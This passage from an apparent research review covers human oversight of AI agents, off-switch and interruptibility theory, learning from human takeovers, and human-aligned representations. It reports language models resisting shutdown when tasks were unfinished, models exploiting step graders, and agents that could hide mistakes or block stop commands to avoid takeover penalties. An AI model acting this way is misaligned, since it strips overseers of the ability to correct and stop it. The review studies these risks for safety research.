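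After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but more of their checks revealed the defect and they interpreted the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so this difference is tentative.

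Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates also varied by defect, from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

A fix rate of 39% could still be worthwhile. If an agent's code is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers who fix 39% of the errors raise overall accuracy as long as they break less than about 2% of the correct code. But a third of the tasks in this experiment had a silent defect. When an agent rarely fails, people have less reason to keep checking its work, so they may catch a smaller share of its errors.

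### Following what the agent did

Agents often display a log of their actions so that people can find errors without redoing the work. In the first of three small studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to run several tasks in Magentic-UI at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people affected noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the log's record that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

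A summary of the agent's work can also mislead people. In the second study, 12 people judged completed tasks using different summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

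The third study tested a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full log. Another 12 people judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary log. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from right answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary log. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new display, instead of 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks beside the requirements contributed. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have one even if the agent had not met it.

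People can sometimes prevent harm without understanding the threat. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of manipulative website design, such as boxes that are already ticked when the page loads. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight recorded runs of OpenAI's Operator agent, which they could pause or reject. The participants avoided ten of the designs more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. They avoided harmful default settings 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising.

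Yet supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many watched only the item or browser tab the agent had chosen. Supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoided the manipulation but left the task unfinished. That caution makes sense when a mistake would be serious, but it would make an agent much less useful for routine work.

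### Why people lose track

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains such failures with two ideas from research on automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Situation awareness* means perceiving and understanding what matters in a changing situation. People build this awareness as they do a task, but someone watching an agent has to reconstruct it from a long, fast-moving record. The supervisor is often also the user, who wants to finish the task and so has a reason to approve the next step.

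Mitchell and colleagues also raise a concern that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system takes over more work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared for the rare cases in which they must intervene. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim that attention fades during a session. A gradual loss of skill is harder to test. In their experiments with participants, Dissanayake, Grunde-McLaughlin, Tang and their colleagues observed each person for a single session, which is too short to measure such a loss.

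Poor oversight could also affect training. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not measured it.

Many of the proposed remedies come from research on other kinds of automation. Reviewers could write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, to avoid anchoring on it. Software could check whatever requires no judgment, group related actions into a single review and ask for approval only when a decision needs a person. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

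The proposals are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who supervise agents. They also warn that tracking how carefully employees review an agent is a form of workplace surveillance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study showed that an interface people find helpful may make them more confident without helping them find more errors.

### What a well-timed correction can do

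An overseer can rescue a failing agent midway, at least when the overseer is another AI model. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had agents do office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. Before each action that the agent couldn't undo, an AI overseer saw the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it. The overseer could intervene only once and didn't know whether the run would otherwise fail.

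The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention and ran the agent five times from the replacement action and five times from its original one. If the agent succeeded four times with the correction and once without it, the correction's effect was 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. This comparison removes the benefit of getting another attempt. That benefit may have inflated some of the gains from editing reasoning traces.

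On 62 runs that were heading for failure, five overseers raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points on average. They also intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that were heading for success. These false alarms did no harm on average, because the overseer usually made a refund or sent an email in place of the agent, and the agent still completed the task. By contrast, the automatic critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested made one agent much less successful by undoing its actions.

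But Canale and Soulis had selected runs with stable outcomes. They kept a successful run only if the agent succeeded without help in at least four of five repetitions, so an intervention was unlikely to make those runs fail. Failures also made up 71% of the runs, far more than most users would tolerate. If an agent failed on only 2 of 100 tasks, an overseer that performed like the best one in the experiment would rescue about one of the two failures and interrupt about eight tasks that were going well.

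Correcting a run as it happens can be harder than diagnosing it afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 31 percentage points when it supervised live, and by 45 points when it saw the entire run and knew the run had failed. When supervising live, it often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no detectable difference.

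Correcting an earlier mistake may also help more than fixing the final step. When GPT-6.1 Sol diagnosed failed runs but could correct only the last step, the gain fell from 45 points to 28. But the researchers could rewind their simulated company to any point, and a real company can't take back an email it has sent. A human overseer would also have had to review an average of 17 actions per run, and might not have done so as well as the models did.

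### Agreeing on the task before the agent starts

People don't have to watch an agent as closely if they can clear up misunderstandings before it starts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people without technical training specify a website. It divides the project into a tree of small decisions, such as how customers pay or what visitors may upload. For each decision, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses these answers to adjust later questions, and a model then turns the answers into a requirements document for a coding agent.

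For the main test, the researchers had AI models write requirements for 37 cases based on real websites. A simulated user knew these requirements but began with only a short request. The alignment score is the share of the requirements that the final document met:

| Model | No questions | Ordinary dialogue | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
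| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report that structured questions improved scores by up to 54%. That figure is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary dialogue, which did worse than asking no questions at all. Compared with the better of those two alternatives for each model, structured questions raised the score by 33% for GPT-5, 4% for Claude and 19% for Gemini. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions without this help.

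The researchers also had an agent build websites from the documents. An AI judge gave the sites built with structured questions a score of 0.656 and those built without any questions 0.338. Human judges, who saw only the sites that ran successfully, gave them 0.520 and 0.453. One real user tried the system on ten cases, and the scores rose as they answered more questions. The approach looks promising, but these results provide little evidence of how much different people would gain. The simulated users also knew what they wanted from the start, unlike the mathematicians who discovered missing constraints while working with AlphaEvolve.

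Other research supports letting people take part in both planning and the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of Magentic-UI and two similar tools, CowPilot and Cocoa, in which people and agents together outperformed agents working alone. They also cite evidence that taking part in planning doesn't teach people when to trust an agent. Joint planning may therefore improve the work without making people better at spotting the errors that remain. In another test of collaboration with real users, communication errors occurred in 65% of cases.

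### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the law, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

A developer can supply some of this by building a stop button or a way to undo an action, but recognizing an anomaly and resisting automation bias depend on the overseer's skill, attention and workload. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could test, change or reject the agent's code and knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, yet they left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. An organization that gives its staff only a stop button and a warning about automation bias therefore has little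 reason to expect effective oversight.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". They recommend giving agents wider powers only where there is evidence that people or software can detect failures and recover from them.

Testing human overseers with planted errors could provide some of that evidence, much as Green would require agencies to show that their planned reviews work. The test should also include correct work, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Errors should be infrequent and sessions long, because people may be more alert than usual when they expect a trap or have just started work.

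## When should a system accept a person's correction?

A stop button works only if the system lets people use it. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to resist, because it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to test for this and cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown. Researchers have used simple games to work out when a system that tries to serve a person should let that person stop it. The answers depend on what each side knows and how often the person makes mistakes. Training adds another difficulty, because a system that learns from experience also learns from being corrected.

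### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering a single action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off is worth zero to the person.

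Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate r, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − r) − 0.4 × 10 × r = 6 − 10r

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, as long as the person's error rate, r, is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10r, so the break-even error rate falls to 0.05. In both cases, the robot should wait if the person would be wrong less often than the robot would be by acting.

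The rule changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. If a good action gains 10 but a bad one loses 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good gets an average of 4.5 from acting and 9.5 − 14.5r from waiting for a person whose error rate is r. It should wait even if the person errs a third of the time. High stakes can therefore justify deferring to someone much less reliable than the system.

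Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, the robot can't lose by waiting for the person's decision, and it gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The gain comes from the information that the person's choice provides about the action's value. A switch triggered at random would provide no such information, so waiting would never beat the better of the other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

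They also modeled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic they are. If β is 10, they misjudge an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, but almost never misjudge one worth 100. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

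Here S is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot should wait for the person when it is very uncertain about the action's value and the person's choices closely track that value. A car driving a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, so it shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

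Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's uncertainty should match what it really knows. Making a robot extremely uncertain would ensure that it always waits, but it couldn't tell which action to propose, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

The argument assumes that the robot already aims at the person's good, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes achieving this as a difficult open problem. It also assumes a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the action's value in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide. Finally, the argument assumes that asking has no downside. In the example with equal stakes, even a person who never makes mistakes adds only 0.5 in expected value when the robot is 95% sure, so asking isn't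 worthwhile if the interruption loses more value than that. The interruptions could easily outweigh the benefit for a coding agent that requests permission hundreds of times.

### Following orders or inferring preferences

People also give orders, and an order can be mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In the paper's model, an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as a flight's price and travel time. The person knows the weights, and usually but not always orders the best option. The second robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and picks the best action according to that estimate, even if the person has just ordered something else.

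If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot in every round. In the long run it does better, unless the person always gives the best order. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only optimal orders. A more erratic person leaves the robot more room to improve on obedience, but that person's orders are also weaker evidence, so the improvement takes longer.

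A feature missing from the robot's model can reverse this result. Suppose a traveler dislikes overnight flights, but the model includes only price and travel time. When the traveler orders a more expensive daytime flight, the robot treats the order as a mistake and books the cheaper one. In simulations, robots with missing features sometimes did worse than the obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but eventually outperformed the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

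One proposed test for missing features has the robot obey for an initial period and check whether its model of the person's preferences can explain each order on its own. Almost any sensible order is the best choice for some set of preferences, so if the model often can't explain an order, it probably lacks a feature and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

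These results assume that people's preferences are fixed and that their errors follow a known formula. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve refined their goals as they worked, so a system that estimated their goals from early instructions could have resisted later ones. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right, since designers are unlikely to know which features they have left out.

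### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game gives the person all the relevant information, but an agent that has just read hundreds of files knows things its user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side has only part of the information. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

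| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should accept, because it is worth +2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, the average rises to 7/4. In this example, the best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

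If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user would run the code only when the versions match. The average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the user would make every decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without loss.

Giving the user only some of the missing information can instead make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three system versions, the best assistant asked less often when the user could see the full version number, though the average result improved from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send more kinds of message can also make it ask less often, unless it can convey everything it knows. In this model, more information leads to better results but does not always give the human more control.

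The model assumes that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that the payoffs capture everything the user cares about. Garber and colleagues doubt the last assumption. A user may want software to ask before it deletes files, even if asking makes the result slightly worse on average, and the payoff table does not include that preference.

Some researchers want systems to accept shutdown for reasons other than uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of built-in values guarantees the assistant will accept shutdown in an adapted version of this game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach doesn't require a system to be unsure what people want.

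### Interruptions that change what a system learns

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward. If people interrupt it often enough, it may learn to avoid situations in which they interrupt. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This cuts the average reward for working outside to roughly 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have it carry boxes.

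Orseau and Armstrong call a system *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does can depend on how its learning algorithm values actions. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the one the system actually takes. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, an operator forces one worth 0, and the discount is 0.9. With no immediate reward, Q-learning values the earlier action at 9, as if nobody had interfered, while Sarsa values it at 0 and learns to avoid it. A simple change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible.

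Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the operator overrides the robot's own actions, for instance by making it drive indoors. If a person instead picks the robot up and carries it back to the warehouse, its data will include trips outside that ended this way, and Q-learning will learn to value going outside less. The proof also requires that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to try every action in every situation, and it covers only what the robot learns in the long run. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) likewise found that some common algorithms ignore such overrides, while others learn to avoid overrides that reduce their reward.

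Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so a system has nothing to learn from being interrupted. This assumption works when a person calls a robot in from the rain. But when a person steps in because the robot is about to drop an egg, the robot should learn from the interruption.

### Learning from human takeovers

Engineers often train robots by having them copy human demonstrations. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that small errors can then accumulate. A gripper that drifts off an object may end up in a position that no demonstration covers. If a person takes control at that point, the robot gets an example of how to recover from its own mistake.

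*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined such takeovers with reinforcement learning. An operator watched a robot arm practice and could take over with a 3D mouse. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded nearly every time on most tasks, which included assembling a computer motherboard and fitting a timing belt. On average, their success rate was about twice that of robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data. Operators may also intervene less as training goes on. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), they intervened most at the start, and their interventions fell to zero as the robot learned.

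Takeovers can also reinforce the mistakes that prompt them. In these systems, a *critic* estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and the robot learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Suppose a robot grips a latch badly, a person takes over and closes the latch, and the robot receives the reward for success. The critic then credits the bad grip with part of the reward, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat that grip.

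*TORL-VLA* (2026) uses an *intervention-censored critic* alongside an ordinary one to avoid giving a robot's bad actions credit for a person's correction. The robot acts in chunks of ten small steps, with a discount of 0.99 per step. Suppose the situation after a bad chunk is worth 0.8 because a person is about to fix it. An ordinary critic learns to value the chunk at 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8, or about 0.72. The censored critic leaves out everything after the chunk and subtracts a penalty of 1 for the takeover, so it learns a value of −1. The robot still learns to imitate the person's correction.

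In the latch-locking data, the ordinary critic rated the robot's actions just before a takeover at 0.25 on average and its other actions at 0.33, so it barely distinguished them. The censored critic rated them at −1.00 and 0.07. Both critics had trained on this data, so the ratings don't show how well either would predict takeovers in new situations.

The complete system placed a cup, locked a latch and moved an egg in a single run in 28 of 30 trials, compared with 12 for a standard robot model. Much of that gain came from elsewhere, since a version with touch sensing but no learning from takeovers already succeeded 21 times. The number of takeovers in late training is a better measure of the critic's effect:

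| Last 50 practice runs on the latch | Without censored critic | With censored critic |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per run | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Share of steps under human control | 25% | 18% |
| Runs without any takeover | 12% | 40% |

These counts come from one stage of one task and depend on when the operator chose to step in. In the final tests, removing either the censored critic or the touch information used in online learning lowered success on individual tasks from 29 or 30 out of 30 to between 26 and 28. Differences that small could be partly due to chance.

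In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem by identifying the stretch before a takeover in which the robot began to lose progress. If the critic rates the robot's action at the moment of takeover above the person's correction, the software lowers the value of that stretch by up to the difference. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 58.0% with Luo, Xu and colleagues' method to 82.5% with the new one, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On assembly, the hardest task, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The new method also trains the robot directly to move toward the person's action and away from its own, so the lowered values explain only part of the gain. The older method's 58.0% is also far below the near-perfect results that Luo, Xu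 and colleagues reported on their own tasks, so these comparisons depend heavily on the setup.

Both remedies assume that the person was right to step in. *TORL-VLA* acknowledges that its method depends on takeovers reliably signalling that failure is coming. If an operator takes over too early, the method treats a good action as a bad one, and people who oversee software agents often misjudge when to step in. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) limits the effect of such mistakes by keeping predicted takeovers out of the reward and the critic. The predictions affect only which actions the robot chooses, so designers can remove their effect without changing the robot's estimates of the task itself.

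Penalizing takeovers also gives a system an incentive to prevent them, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. A robot arm can't disconnect its operator's mouse, so it can avoid the penalty only by giving the operator less reason to step in. A software agent that can hide its mistakes or block the stop command could avoid the penalty without doing the task any better.

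## Does training a model to represent and reason as people do make it more reliable?

People would have less to correct if AI systems learned to represent the world and reason about it more as people do. Researchers have tried to train models to do this using human judgments of which images are alike, which cues are irrelevant and which reasoning steps are sound. The training often makes models more reliable, especially when they have few examples to learn from. But it can erase useful knowledge, and models can learn to score well on the judgments without becoming more reliable.

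### The odd one out

Psychologists study how people organize objects by showing them three images and asking which is least like the other two. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background color and texture.

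To find a model's choice, researchers measure how similar its activations are for each pair of images and take the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They compare the model's choices with those in THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million human choices about images of 1,854 kinds of object. People often disagree, so even the best possible predictor would match only about two-thirds of the human choices, while guessing would match a third.

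Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, found almost no correlation (0.099) between an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people. Training data and objective affected this agreement much more than model size and architecture, which made little difference.

### Reshaping representations without losing detail

To train a model on people's choices of the odd one out among three images, an algorithm first turns the model's similarity scores into probabilities. If two images have similarity s, the probability that they are the closest pair is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all three pairs. Suppose a model scores fox and starfish at 2, fox and cat at 1, and cat and starfish at 0. The cat then has a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the starfish 24% and the fox 9%. If people pick the starfish, training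 adjusts the model's representations to raise the starfish's probability.

Pursuing this goal alone does a lot of damage. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, applied a single learned transformation to the representations of CLIP, the network that matches images with text. They then tested how well a simple classifier could learn new categories from five examples each:

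| Version of CLIP | Agreement with people on THINGS | Average accuracy from five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% |
| Fitted to human choices only | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Fitted to human choices, with local structure preserved | 60.1% | 69.9% |

The human choices mostly concern unrelated objects, so they show that a dog is more like a cat than a truck, but not which breeds of dog look alike. A transformation fitted only to these choices can scramble fine distinctions without any penalty. After this transformation, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbor. The better version adds a penalty for changing which images lie close together, and 76.3% of images kept the same nearest neighbor. It agreed with people just as often, so the 20-point loss in accuracy was unnecessary.

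A control experiment suggests that the content of the human choices mattered. Training on answers that people had not chosen either changed nothing or made the model substantially worse. Even with real choices, the method didn't consistently help models trained only on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that these models lack some of the concepts people use to compare objects.

### From human choices to millions of generated labels

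A single transformation can only rearrange what a model already represents. To retrain whole networks, engineers need far more images than THINGS contains, or the networks overfit to those few images and forget earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, later published in *Nature*, solved this with a method called AligNet:

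1. They made a *teacher* by fitting a transformation to a large vision model, again with a penalty for distorting its original structure. The teacher learned how divided people were over each choice as well as which image they picked. It matched 61.7% of human choices, when the maximum was about 66.7%.
2. They grouped the images in ImageNet by the teacher's representations and drew triplets with two images from one group and one from another. The teacher then estimated the probability of each possible choice, which produced millions of labels without asking more people.
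3. They trained other vision models, the *students*, to match these probabilities. A penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values.

The researchers tested the retrained models on new choices by 473 people. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the retrained models agreed with the majority of people 66% to 69% of the time, up from 36% to 57% for the original models. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time, so the retrained models were better than a typical person at predicting the most common answer, as GPT-4.5 was at predicting social norms. On finer distinctions within a category, most models improved, but they stayed below the human level of 66%. The retrained models also became less certain about the triplets on which people took longer to decide.

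Retraining made the models' representations more useful for other tasks too. With one labeled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every model also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On photographs that models tend to misclassify but people don't, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

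These are net gains, so they don't show how many right answers became wrong. The students also learned from a strong teacher, which could have helped them even without the human choices. The 2023 experiment isolates the human contribution better, and its gain from five examples was only about two points.

### More humanlike isn't always better

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that a moderately humanlike model can be worse than one that is very unlike people. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to A than to B?" If the student's own representations would reverse a share ε of the answers, each answer conveys

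1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. If ε is 0.1, the student needs about 1.9 answers to learn what a perfectly matched student would learn from one. If ε is 0.4, it needs about 34. If ε is 0.5, the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. Performance therefore follows a U-shape as human-likeness increases.

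Across 491 vision models, the most humanlike learned best from a few examples, and the least humanlike did better than those in the middle. Robustness followed a similar pattern. By one measure of similarity to people, the five most humanlike models averaged 60% accuracy on photographs that often fool image classifiers, compared with 31% for the five least humanlike and 10% for the five closest to average similarity.

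The upturn at the low end is weaker evidence for the theory. The theory puts the worst point at 50% disagreement, but the statistical test measured each model's distance from the average model. The BEiT family of models had very low human-likeness but learned well from few examples, probably for reasons unrelated to reversed answers. The correlations also can't show what happens when engineers deliberately make a model more humanlike, as in AligNet.

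Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, later trained models on people's judgments about images with similar content but different layout, pose, color or number of objects. Counting improved in 35 of 36 comparisons and depth estimation in 27 of 36, but classification of natural images got worse. Training on the broader judgments in THINGS instead made models worse at counting and at finding matching products. Judgments about layout and number are useful for counting, but they can lead a classifier to confuse similar-looking images from different categories.

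*The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* used a more direct test, training over 60 vision models either toward or away from reference representations, including brain responses. The models trained away from them performed worse, which suggests that good performance needs some shared structure. But comparing the two extremes doesn't show that moving an ordinary model closer to people would improve it, and some of the references were other neural networks.

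Resembling people gives a model little protection against attackers who make tiny changes to an image to cause an error. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness, and similarity to human behavior explained about 7%, and only for the weakest attack. A few specific measures predicted robustness much better, notably whether a model relied on shape or texture. Robust models also don't necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 17 models built to resist such attacks agreed with people 61% to 73% of the time, well below the human ceiling of 86% to 88%.

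Humanlike representations may also make models more transparent. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those whose broad similarity judgments matched people's were easier for people to interpret, while performance on standard tasks was unrelated to interpretability. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that making a model more humanlike could be worthwhile even if its accuracy stays the same.

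People's judgments of similarity also change with context, so a model has no single human standard to copy. Asked to pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a person might group the two vehicles or the two images with animals. In an example from *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), people who also saw a deer picked the canoe. Letting similarity scores vary with such context improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%, even for models that AligNet had already retrained.

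### Correcting the reasons for an answer

Similarity judgments reshape a whole representation, but people can also tell a model to ignore a particular cue. For example, in a widely used collection of skin images, colored patches appear beside many harmless moles but none of the cancers, so a model can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a way to train against such cues. A person marks the part of an image that should not affect the answer. The algorithm calculates how much the answer would change if those pixels changed slightly, and adds the square of this sensitivity, times a constant λ, to the usual training loss. If λ is 0.1 and the sensitivity to a patch is 3, the penalty is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If the model halves its sensitivity, the penalty falls to about 0.2, so training pushes the model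 to use the rest of the image.

One standard test uses handwritten digits with a small gray square in a corner. In training, the shade of the square reveals the digit, but in testing it doesn't. *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reported about 60% accuracy after ordinary training. Three methods that penalize reliance on the square each raised this to 97% or more.

The result is convincing because the test images were changed to make the squares misleading. A model might avoid the penalty with an explanation that looks right while still using the squares in some other way, but it would then fail on these images. However, the researchers had added the squares themselves and knew exactly which pixels to mark. A dermatologist would first have to notice that the patches were a problem, and would find it harder to mark a cue that affects the whole image, such as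 lighting.

### Rewarding steps or results

With language models, people can judge the written reasoning as well as the final answer. Early evidence favored doing so, at least when the quality of the reasoning mattered. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared rewarding only final answers with supervising the reasoning steps on school mathematics. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less human labeling, but models often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. Reducing this required feedback on the steps, or a judge that had learned to imitate that feedback. The best system had faulty reasoning behind 3.4% of its right answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

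Lightman and colleagues (2023) then collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the research behind OpenAI's announcement on process supervision. A model wrote many solutions to each competition problem, and a trained judge picked one. A judge trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on final answers. But the team did not use either judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, and it is during such training that a model could learn to game the judge.

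DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when it developed its reasoning model R1, and in 2025 gave three reasons for abandoning the idea. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And if a model grades the steps, the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so engineers have to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek instead mainly rewarded correct final answers, which raised the accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

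R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1's reasoning easier for people to follow, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

Rewarding only results works when software can check them, as with numerical answers or programs that have good tests. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare, and a right conclusion can follow from a bad argument. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025, DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning and trained a model to grade whole proofs for rigor. Developers can therefore reward results when they have a dependable check and judge the reasoning otherwise.

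### Approving a step without rewarding what follows

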